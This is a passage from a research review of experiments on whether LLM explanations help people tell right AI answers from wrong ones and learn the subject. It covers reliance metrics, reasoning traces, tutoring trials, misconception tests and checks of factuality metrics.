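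Without highlights, people switched to wrong advice in 28.1% of cases (an RSR of 71.9%) and to right advice in 29.6%. They mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong, so the high RSR is weak evidence that they could recognise wrong advice, though Schemmer and colleagues read it that way. With highlights, the figures were 30.5% and 38.9%, which suggests a slight ability to tell right advice from wrong.

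The two scores can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations based on features of the input, but a lower RSR than no explanation at all. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, little research has tested whether they are valid across domains. The measures also require people to attempt the question first, which may make them more attached to their own answer, and which is pointless when they have no idea what the answer is.

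### When the AI is no better than the person

Many early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the participants. In a study of fake reviews, for example, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. Anything that made participants agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, and they would have done best by always agreeing with it.

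Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. People who also saw an explanation of that answer scored 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task.

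On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, so the AI's mistakes were obvious and may have made participants wary of it.

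They also tried explaining the AI's two most likely answers whenever its confidence was low. This made people less likely to agree with low-confidence answers, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy, which also depends on working out which of those answers are wrong.

### One-sided explanations, two-sided explanations and reasoning traces

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested the kinds of text that LLM users now see, whereas the AI systems in those studies didn't write their own explanations in prose. DeepSeek-R1 answered mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problem themselves.

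There were five conditions with 25 people in each. Everyone saw the question and the answer. One group saw nothing else. The others also saw one of the following:

- a one-sided explanation, in which another LLM argued that the answer was correct
- a two-sided explanation, in which that LLM argued both for and against the answer
- the reasoning trace, which is DeepSeek-R1's full chain of thought
- a short summary of the trace

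Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus of $0.25 for each correct judgement. Palod and colleagues report precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the acceptance of right answers). Since there were equal numbers of right and wrong answers, we can work out how many wrong ones people accepted:

acceptance of wrong answers = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

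For reasoning traces, this is 0.76 × 0.421 ÷ 0.579, or 55%. The table gives the results for all five conditions, with d′ and c calculated from the acceptance rates.

| Shown with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 47% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 44% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
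| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 41% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 45% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 42% | 0.57 | −0.42 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, reasoning traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as two-sided explanations did (d′ of 0.57 against 0.54), and people in both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. The groups differed in c, because people who read traces accepted more answers, both right and wrong. The d′ values therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Summaries also led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, though by small margins, while Palod and colleagues say that only two-sided explanations did both.

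The better format then depends on how bad each mistake is. For 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, with a penalty of 2 points for accepting a wrong answer and 1 for rejecting a right one, the total penalty would be 126 points with two-sided explanations and 134 with traces. With the penalties reversed, the totals would be 111 and 103. Someone checking drug doses might therefore prefer two-sided explanations, and someone looking for ideas to test might prefer traces.

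The sample is too small to rank the formats with confidence. Each condition produced about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so the standard error is roughly 0.19 for each d′ and about 0.26 for a difference between two conditions. Even the largest difference, 0.38 between traces and the answer alone, could be due to chance. This calculation also understates the uncertainty, because it treats all judgements as independent even though each person made eight, four of them on questions that everyone saw. Palod and colleagues don't report significance tests for these comparisons. The increase in overall acceptance with traces and one-sided explanations is somewhat better supported, at about two standard errors.

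The results also varied with what people knew. When participants said they couldn't solve a problem, they judged 58.9% of answers correctly with traces, 56.7% with two-sided explanations and 46.7% with the answer alone. When they said they knew the solution, they judged 80.0% correctly with the answer alone and 61.5% with a two-sided explanation. These subgroups are smaller still, but arguments against an answer could plausibly mislead someone who knows the solution. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had solved a calculus problem correctly, and the arguments against its answer mostly listed slips that someone might make, such as getting −1 for a step whose result is 1, without showing that the model had made any of them.

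Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which format worked. They said that 83.0% of one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of traces, even though a different model had written the one-sided explanations after the AI had answered. People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged more answers correctly when they found it unhelpful (66.7%, compared with 55.8%). Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong. Perhaps the model's reasoning was harder to follow when it had difficulty with a question, which would make a reader's confusion a useful warning.

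### More persuasion, same accuracy

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 320 people. Participants read a short profile and predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction. Three-quarters also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

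The type of explanation had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.44), but it affected how often people followed the model's predictions (p = 0.03). They followed them significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. Extreme persuasion worked less well, possibly because participants found it unconvincing, and it slowed their decisions.

An exploratory analysis suggests why accuracy stayed the same. The explanations increased acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones. When there are only two possible answers, and q is the share of the model's predictions that are right:

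change in accuracy = q × (rise in acceptance of right answers) − (1 − q) × (rise in acceptance of wrong answers)

If a model is right 70% of the time, and acceptance rises by 4 percentage points for right predictions and 9 for wrong ones, people's accuracy rises by only 2.8 − 2.7 = 0.1 points, even though they have become worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Marusich and colleagues show separate results for right and wrong predictions only in a chart and didn't plan that analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than their result for overall reliance.

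*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Explanations raised its measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

### A case where explanations helped

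Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a large benefit. They gave 80 university students, 20 in each condition, ten LSAT questions each, along with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that six of its answers were right and four were wrong.

| Shown with the question | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
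|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and LLM explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students who read the LLM's explanations scored 24 points higher than those who saw only its answers, and did better than the LLM alone (60%). Greater trust can't account for this, since they also corrected more of the LLM's mistakes. We can't calculate exactly how often students accepted the LLM's wrong answers, because the questions had four options and a student could reject the LLM's wrong answer but choose another wrong one. With the LLM's explanations, students accepted at most 52.5% of its wrong answers, which implies a d′ of at least 1.17.

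The content of the explanations may matter more than the fact that an LLM wrote them. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to describe in a sentence or two how each of the four options related to the argument in the question, and they showed students the unedited output. Students could therefore compare the descriptions, which is closer to Palod and colleagues' two-sided format than to an argument for a single answer. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who condensed those for the right options from a preparation book. For the wrong options, they invented supporting arguments in the same tone, which would make a wrong answer harder to spot.

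The study is also small. In each condition, all the evidence about wrong answers comes from 20 students and four questions, so one or two explanations with an obvious flaw could account for much of the improvement. The paper gives identical test statistics for the differences in accuracy and in error correction, which suggests a copying mistake in one of them. The advantage in accuracy is large enough to take seriously, but the experiment needs to be repeated with more questions. The researchers also didn't test whether students could later solve similar questions without help.

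### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether links to sources help. Each of 308 people answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, using an AI that was right half the time. The AI's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil.

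| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Without help, d′ was negative because the wrong answers to these questions sounded more believable than the right ones. Sources raised d′ by 0.48, about three standard errors. With explanations, people accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, and the effect on d′ was small enough to be due to chance. Adding an explanation to the sources also led people to accept more of both, and d′ stayed about the same as with sources alone.

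Of the 308 participants, 189 didn't click on any links. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links and didn't click. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links may not account for the whole difference. The links in this study were real and mostly accurate, and false or irrelevant ones could make a wrong answer look better supported.

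Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its own population figures, about 213 million out of 430 million, work out to just under half. People accepted the wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

### Confidence that matches the model's

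Accepting or rejecting an answer is a coarse measure, because someone can accept two answers with very different levels of confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate the probability that an LLM's answer was correct after reading its explanation, then compared these estimates with the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. Users don't normally see the model's probabilities.

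Their main measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read the models' ordinary explanations and 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities. If ratings follow bell curves with equal spread, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 to 0.4 for people and 0.9 to 1.1 for the models. The explanations therefore left out much of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers to doubt.

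Steyvers and colleagues also measured *calibration*, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. They sorted the ratings into bands, such as 80% to 90%, and calculated:

calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of ratings in the band) × |average confidence − share of answers that were right|

AUC measures how well people's confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, which calibration error does not. If a model is right 55% of the time, someone who gives every answer a confidence of 55% has a calibration error of 0 but an AUC of 0.5, which is chance. On the multiple-choice questions, people were mostly overconfident in the LLMs. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

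Changing the wording worked better. The researchers had the models write explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and showed them to participants regardless of the model's actual confidence. When they analysed only the cases in which the wording matched that confidence, both calibration and AUC were better than with ordinary explanations.

This approach depends on the model being less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. In the LSAT study, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, and students who saw the probabilities did no better than those who saw only the answers. Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities from the model's internal scores, whereas Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to state them, which may be one reason the results differed.

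### Why explanations help in some cases and not in others

Explanations can help people catch errors only if people can tell explanations of wrong answers from explanations of right ones. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people rated how well the AI justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. When it gave an explanation without sources, the ratings were nearly identical, averaging 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

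Readers are more likely to tell right answers from wrong ones when they can check the reasoning. An LSAT question contains the whole argument, so a student can compare each claim in the explanation with the text. A profile of a student or a worker doesn't let readers check a prediction this way. GPT-4o's explanation might be that few absences point to a pass, which is reasonable and may be true in general, but this student might still fail. Even participants who read the explanation carefully couldn't tell from it which predictions would turn out wrong.

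The form of the task may matter too. Cohen and colleagues also tested visual puzzles in which people worked out the missing image in a pattern. Explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't improve accuracy over its answers alone. Students who read them followed 84.2% of its right answers but found the right answer in only 16.2% of the cases where it was wrong. That was the lowest rate of any format, though the differences between formats could be due to chance. In a separate experiment with 27 students, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation raised confidence but not accuracy, which was 48.8%. Explanations that describe shapes in words may be harder to check, but the visual puzzles and the LSAT questions also used different models, which may explain part of the difference in results.

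The model's error rate determines how much people can gain by being selective. Suppose the participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment had kept the same acceptance rates with a model that was right 90% of the time. Those who read traces would have made the correct decision in 73% of cases and those who read two-sided explanations in 66%, while someone who accepted every answer would have scored 90%. People would probably accept more answers from a model they knew to be that good. But an explanation that prompts doubt improves on accepting everything only if it leads people to reject more wrong answers than right ones, which is hard when only 10% of answers are wrong. Such an explanation may still be worthwhile where accepting a single wrong answer would do serious harm.

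Accurate models are also harder to study. If only 5% of answers are wrong, 25 people judging eight answers each will see about ten wrong ones in total, too few to measure reliably how often people accept wrong answers. Researchers therefore include more errors than users would normally see. They can then use the acceptance rates they measured to calculate accuracy and false trust at a realistic error rate. This calculation assumes that people watch for errors just as closely when errors are rare. If people become less watchful after a long run of right answers, an experiment in which half the answers are wrong will overestimate how carefully they check answers in normal use.

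## Do readers understand the subject better afterwards?

Someone can correctly accept an LLM's answer to one question and be no better prepared to answer the next. This matters to students and anyone else who will later have to work without the LLM. *Felt understanding* is how well readers think they understand a subject, while *demonstrated understanding* is what they can do with it, such as answering questions or solving problems. An explanation can raise either one without raising the other.

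### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they understand how things work better than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants in their study first rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

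People may confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. They want instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. Someone who can operate the speaker may therefore report that they understand it.

When people rate their own understanding lower after trying to explain something, they haven't necessarily found a specific gap in their knowledge. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that these ratings also fall after people explain an unrelated phenomenon, so the exercise may just make them more modest. Either way, someone who reads an LLM's explanation doesn't have to come up with their own, so they may keep an inflated view of what they know.

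### Measures of understanding, from weakest to strongest

1. Satisfaction ratings ask readers whether an explanation was clear or helpful, or whether they feel they understand.
2. Comprehension questions with the explanation in view test whether readers can find and interpret information. A reader can often answer by copying a sentence.
3. Tests without the explanation also require readers to remember it.
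4. Transfer tests ask readers to apply what they learned to new problems.
5. Delayed tests, given days or weeks later, show whether the learning lasted.

The order is approximate, because readers might pass a delayed test by reciting a memorised sentence. New problems given after a delay provide the best evidence.

Satisfaction ratings are common because they are easy to collect. In *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard*, Deriyeva and Paassen (2025) asked 12 people with university teaching experience to compare explanations of students' progress. These raters strongly preferred an LLM's explanations to those by human teachers. The paper concludes that LLM explanations can enhance learning, but the students were simulated and the study did not test what real students would learn. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that adding LLM explanations to charts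 about an AI system's decisions raised people's *perceived* understanding and trust.

In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) classified 88 papers on LLM tutoring by the strongest evidence each provided. Only ten measured human learning, and only one of those met their criterion for transfer or delayed retention. Adak and colleagues point out that many of the others never claimed to show learning, because they studied components such as simulated students.

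### Learning gain and the calibration gap

Normalised learning gain has the same form as Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), but uses a reader's test scores before and after the explanation:

normalised learning gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

It shows what share of the missing marks the reader gained. A second measure compares felt and demonstrated understanding:

calibration gap = rated understanding − tested understanding

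Both parts need the same scale, so researchers can ask readers to predict their test score. A positive gap means overconfidence.

Suppose one group reads a vivid story explaining why the Moon has phases, and another reads a plain description of where the Sun, Earth and Moon are at each phase.

| | Vivid story | Plain description |
|---|---|---|
| Average liking (1–5) | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Test score before | 40% | 40% |
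| Test score after | 52% | 70% |
| Readers' own prediction of that score | 85% | 72% |
| Normalised learning gain | 0.12 ÷ 0.60 = 0.20 | 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.50 |
| Calibration gap | 33 points | 2 points |

Readers liked the story more and learned less from it. A researcher who collected only ratings would choose the wrong explanation.

Both measures can be misleading. An average gap of 2 points might come from very overconfident readers offsetting very underconfident ones. Normalised gain, like NSG, is unstable when starting scores are high, though calculating it from group averages avoids the most severe instability.

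### Who chooses to read the explanation?

A higher test score after an explanation doesn't show that the explanation caused it. In *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025) studied 885 college students training as tutors. In seven short online lessons, the trainees wrote what they would say to a pupil, for example after the pupil made a mistake. Some could ask GPT-3.5 for feedback that explained any problem with their reply and suggested better wording. Everyone also received ordinary feedback on the right approach, then took a test on a similar situation.

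Trainees who received the LLM's feedback scored 0.10 standard deviations higher than those who didn't. But where the feedback was available, trainees received it in only about a third of completed lessons, because many didn't ask for it and the system sometimes failed. Those who asked may already have been more motivated.

To correct for this, the researchers built a model that predicted how often a trainee would ask for feedback, based on behaviour such as time spent, number of attempts and length of answers. They then applied it to trainees who had no access to the feedback. Those who would probably have asked for it scored higher even without it. Part of the 0.10 advantage is therefore probably due to differences between the trainees who asked for feedback and those who didn't, rather than to the feedback itself.

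After this correction, access to the feedback made no significant difference overall (−0.08, p = 0.10). The effect was not significantly larger for likely users than for unlikely ones overall (0.04, p = 0.31), but it was in two of the seven lessons (by 0.33 and 0.28). If the seven tests were independent, chance alone would produce two or more significant results only about 4% of the time, so those two lessons deserve a follow-up. Overall, the results only weakly support the claim in the paper's title.

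In the lesson on reacting to errors, whether the LLM's feedback appeared to help depends on the comparison group. Trainees who received it scored 64.2%, about 8 points higher than those who could have received it but didn't (56.5%) and about 9 points lower than those without access (73.4%). Neither comparison isolates the feedback's effect, because the researchers gave everyone access for a period in some lessons, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But 94% of the 332 ratings trainees gave described the feedback as helpful.

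### Was it the explanation, or something else?

Random assignment deals with differences between people who choose to read explanations and those who don't, but the control group determines what a study can show. In *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming*, Bernstein, Patel and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 971 first-year students one of two sets of explanations for short programs. One set was three general summaries by GPT-4o, and the other had separate explanations of what the code does, the concept behind it and the program's goal.

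Students who read the varied explanations answered written questions correctly about 8 percentage points more often on each of three programs (on one, 47.9% against 40.2%). The difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.095). The two groups did equally well on multiple-choice questions, which nearly everyone got right, and found the explanations about equally helpful. The study had no pretest and no group without explanations, so even a clear difference would have shown only that one set of explanations was better, not that either taught students anything. Students also took the test immediately, so it didn't measure how much they retained.

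Different control groups rule out different causes of an improvement:

| Possible cause other than the explanation | Comparison that rules it out |
|---|---|
| Practice, or experience with the first test | The same tests and practice problems, without help |
| Being told the answer | The same problems, with only the correct answer shown afterwards |
| Extra time | The same total time, with the remainder spent on more practice |
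| Reading anything about the subject | An equally long text on the subject that doesn't explain the point |
| Keener people choosing to read | Everyone randomly offered the explanation against everyone not offered it |

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) compared ChatGPT's help with help written by human tutors and with no help, among 274 participants practising mathematics. The learning gain was 17% with ChatGPT's help and 1.85% with no help. The gains from ChatGPT's help and the tutors' help didn't differ significantly. This shows that the help was useful, but it included worked solutions, so participants may have benefited from seeing the answers.

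*Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) better isolated the effect of explanations by comparing LLM explanations with correct answers alone. Participants practised school mathematics problems, then answered similar questions without help. Those who had read explanations learned more than those who had seen only the answers, especially if they had tried each problem before reading.

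A newer experiment found less benefit. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, taught 400 adults to write equations for fencing problems. In one problem, a rectangular yard uses 500 feet of fencing and has a 10-foot gate, so the equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. After each attempt, participants received one of four kinds of feedback:

- the correct equation
- the correct equation and a general explanation of it
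- the same explanation and, after a mistake, a few sentences from Gemini 3.5 Flash about that mistake
- a conversation in which Gemini asked guiding questions until they found the equation or ran out of turns

The test included harder versions of the practice problems, such as a fence with two gates. Personalised explanations were not significantly better than general ones, and explanations didn't reliably improve scores more than the correct answer alone did. Yet participants in the three groups that received more than the correct answer rated their feedback 0.45 standard deviations more helpful.

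That average includes the conversations, but we can estimate the effect of the two written explanations separately from the differences that Asher and colleagues report. Compared with the correct answer alone, written explanations raised perceived helpfulness by about 0.34 standard deviations and scores on the harder practice problems by about 0.11. The standard error is about 0.12 in each case, so the effect on perceived helpfulness is fairly clear, but the effect on learning could be anything from slightly negative to about 0.35. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, so it doesn't contradict Kumar and colleagues. Asher and colleagues also suggest that beginners may struggle to follow explanations, and they had admitted only people who failed a similar problem.

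The guiding questions worked better, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Participants corrected 64% of their mistakes during the conversations, and scored 9 percentage points higher on the harder practice problems than people who read explanations (p = 0.048). They had no advantage on problems that went beyond what they had practised. The conversations also took 13.3 minutes on average, versus about 7 for written explanations, and gave people more attempts. A comparison group that spent the extra six minutes on more fencing problems would have shown whether the questions themselves caused the higher scores.

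This experiment also shows why higher scores on a second test are weak evidence on their own. Average scores on problems about fences with a missing side, which the lesson didn't cover, rose from 15% to 64% (a normalised gain of 0.58), with no detectable difference between types of feedback. Practising related problems probably helped. But the researchers had selected people who got this kind of problem wrong the first time, and some of them would have done better on a second try anyway, so part of the rise may be a statistical artefact.

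### What remains when the help is gone?

Scores during practice can be even more misleading if learners can ask for the answers. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomised trial at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it covered nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and some without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the main results:

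| Compared with students without AI | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower score |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | No better |

Judging the tools by practice scores would have led to the wrong conclusion that both greatly improved learning. Asking students would not have corrected the mistake, because those who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. However, the trial tested access to a chatbot, not the effect of reading its explanations. Students could have the ordinary chatbot do their work for them, which isn't possible with an explanation they get only after attempting the work themselves.

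In two other studies, gains during practice also failed to carry over to test scores. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) describes a university course in which students who got an LLM tutor early had higher homework scores until the rest of the class got it too. They did no better on either midterm exam. In a trial of 248 programming students described in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), some received GPT-4o's feedback on errors and others didn't. On a final test without the feedback, the students who had received it worked faster but didn't score significantly higher.

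An LLM may also help students on a later test without helping them during practice. In *Beyond Access* (2026), statistics students with a guided LLM did no better than others during practice, but on one quiz taken without help they scored 23 points higher than students without an LLM (95% confidence interval 5 to 39). On the final exam they scored 14 points higher, but the interval included zero.

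The largest of the 2026 trials, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), tested learning after a week. It randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee to practise mathematics for one class period with or without an AI tutor. The software was otherwise the same for both groups, with videos, feedback and worked solutions. Half of the students also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

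Each student practised one of two topics, but the later test covered both. This is a useful check because an AI tutor that taught a topic should improve scores on that topic and not on the other. Among students who had to get three answers in a row right, those with the AI scored about 3 percentage points higher on the first type of exercise they had practised, and no higher on the matching exercise they hadn't. The difference was only marginally significant and was the clearest result of several comparisons, but it was roughly as large as the benefit of practising at all.

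The single class period also limited how much of the result could be due to extra time. Students with the AI worked more slowly and completed about one question fewer on the first exercise, but they recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. Requiring three correct answers in a row made students 28.7 percentage points more likely to get three in a row during practice but didn't clearly improve their scores a week later, so good performance in the lesson was a poor sign of lasting learning.

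Students also can't learn from explanations they don't read. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education organisation Khan Academy, for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students' gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI. Almost all of the students tried the tutor, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. The trial is therefore much better evidence of the effect of making a tutor available in schools than of how well its explanations teach students who read them.

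### Has the reader learned an error?

Most tests count correct answers, so a low score doesn't show whether readers learned something false from an explanation or learned nothing. In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) designed a test that can distinguish the two. Each of 149 trainee primary-school teachers watched one of two short videos about force, which had the same narrator and visuals. One correctly explained that a force makes an object accelerate. The other presented a common misconception, that a moving object stores force and stops when the force runs out.

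Each of the nine test questions had two correct options and two that someone with the misconception would choose. The researchers scored the two kinds of answer separately, before and after the video:

| | Correct video | False video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ideas (0–1) | 0.45 → 0.63 | 0.48 → 0.50 |
| Misconceptions (0–1) | 0.33 → 0.35 | 0.34 → 0.65 |
| Felt understanding (1 = strongest, 5 = weakest) | 1.71 | 1.66 |

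The false video produced a normalised gain in correct ideas of only 0.04, compared with 0.33 for the correct one. The second row shows that it also taught the misconception effectively, which a measure of correct ideas alone would miss. Viewers of the two videos felt that they understood force equally well, so asking them how well they understood it would not have revealed the problem. The researchers had expected the false video to produce a stronger feeling of understanding because it fits everyday experience, but the difference was not significant.

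The same method would work for an LLM's explanation. Suppose an LLM persuasively claims that summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun, when the real cause is the tilt of the Earth's axis. Researchers could ask readers whether London would still have a warm summer and a cold winter if the axis weren't tilted. Someone who believes the explanation should say yes, and someone who knows the real cause should say no. Many people already hold this misconception, so the researchers need to ask before and after reading, and compare the result with a group that reads a corrected version. They should ask several such questions without the explanation in view, or readers may repeat a claim they don't believe.

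Some errors do less harm. In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues gave people LLM explanations with arithmetic mistakes and wrong final answers. These people learned less than those who read correct explanations but more than those who saw only the correct answer, possibly because an explanation with an arithmetic mistake can still teach a correct method for solving the next problem. A false idea about force, however, affects every problem a reader applies it to. For that reason, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer taught the correct explanation to everyone who had seen the false video after the experiment ended.

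## How can a correctness metric be checked against cases whose answer is known?

Kulgemeyer and Wittwer knew which misconception to look for in their viewers because they had written it into one of the videos. Researchers can test a metric in a similar way, by giving it explanations that they already know to be right or wrong. Such tests help to establish *construct validity*, the degree to which a score measures what its users say it measures. Four questions are useful here:

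1. Is the score stable when someone repeats the measurement?
2. Does it separate cases known to be good from cases known to be bad?
3. Does it agree with other measures of the same property?
4. Does it differ from measures of other properties?

A stable score can still be worthless. For example, counting the letters in an explanation gives the same number every time. Stability also depends on keeping the setup fixed. When Wang and colleagues reran ElementCheck's verification stage three times on the same sentences, its balanced accuracy averaged 71.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. When they replaced the checking model, GPT-4o-mini, with Qwen3.6-27B, balanced accuracy rose to 75.1%.

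Measures can also agree and still be wrong. ROUGE and BLEU both rank the false explanation of the failed software patch first. The fourth question helps to catch a score that measures something other than what it is meant to. For example, a truth score that rises whenever the text gets longer may be measuring length.

### Planting errors

Many tests of factual metrics start from a correct text, change some of its facts and check whether the score falls. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) reviews several earlier tests. GO FIGURE (2021) found that ROUGE sometimes gave higher scores to summaries with more errors. In FBI (2024), LLM judges missed more than half of the deliberate drops in quality.

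Gharsallah and colleagues took 100 questions with paragraph-long answers and had an LLM paraphrase each answer, then introduce more factual errors at each of four levels. For example, one answer says the Declaration of Independence was adopted on 4 July 1776. The first level changes the date to 5 August 1776, the second also changes the year to 1781, and by the fourth the colonies are breaking away from Spain.

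A good metric should give lower scores at higher levels. Kendall's tau measures this by comparing every pair of answers:

tau = (pairs where level and score rise together − pairs where one rises and the other falls) ÷ all pairs

Five versions of an answer make ten pairs. If the score falls at every level, tau is −1. If the metric puts two neighbouring levels in the wrong order, tau is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8.

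Six LLM judges had taus between −0.70 and −0.86. RAGAS, a tool that splits an answer into claims and compares them with the correct answer, reached −0.95. RAGAS used a different model from the judges, but Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both roles. It reached −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 when it only split the answers into claims and a small specialised model compared them. This suggests that checking claim by claim tracks the number of errors better.

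An answer can contain more errors without being more wrong. The question in the example was who the United States won its independence from. The first three altered versions still name Britain, so they answer it correctly. A metric that counted only the claim the answer depends on would give the same score until the fourth level, and it would do worse on this test as a result.

The test also lacks edits that change the wording but keep the facts, as Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge. Each level changes more of the original words, so even a word-overlap score would probably have fallen from level to level. Chen, Chen and colleagues included edits that keep the facts when they tested judges on scientific claims.

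*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a larger set of planted errors, such as the claim that Samsung televisions run LG's operating system. Fourteen models had to decide whether each passage contained an error. They could also answer "uncertain" for half a point, so a model that always gave that answer would score 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 84% in Chinese and 85% in English, and most of the others scored between 50% and 70%.

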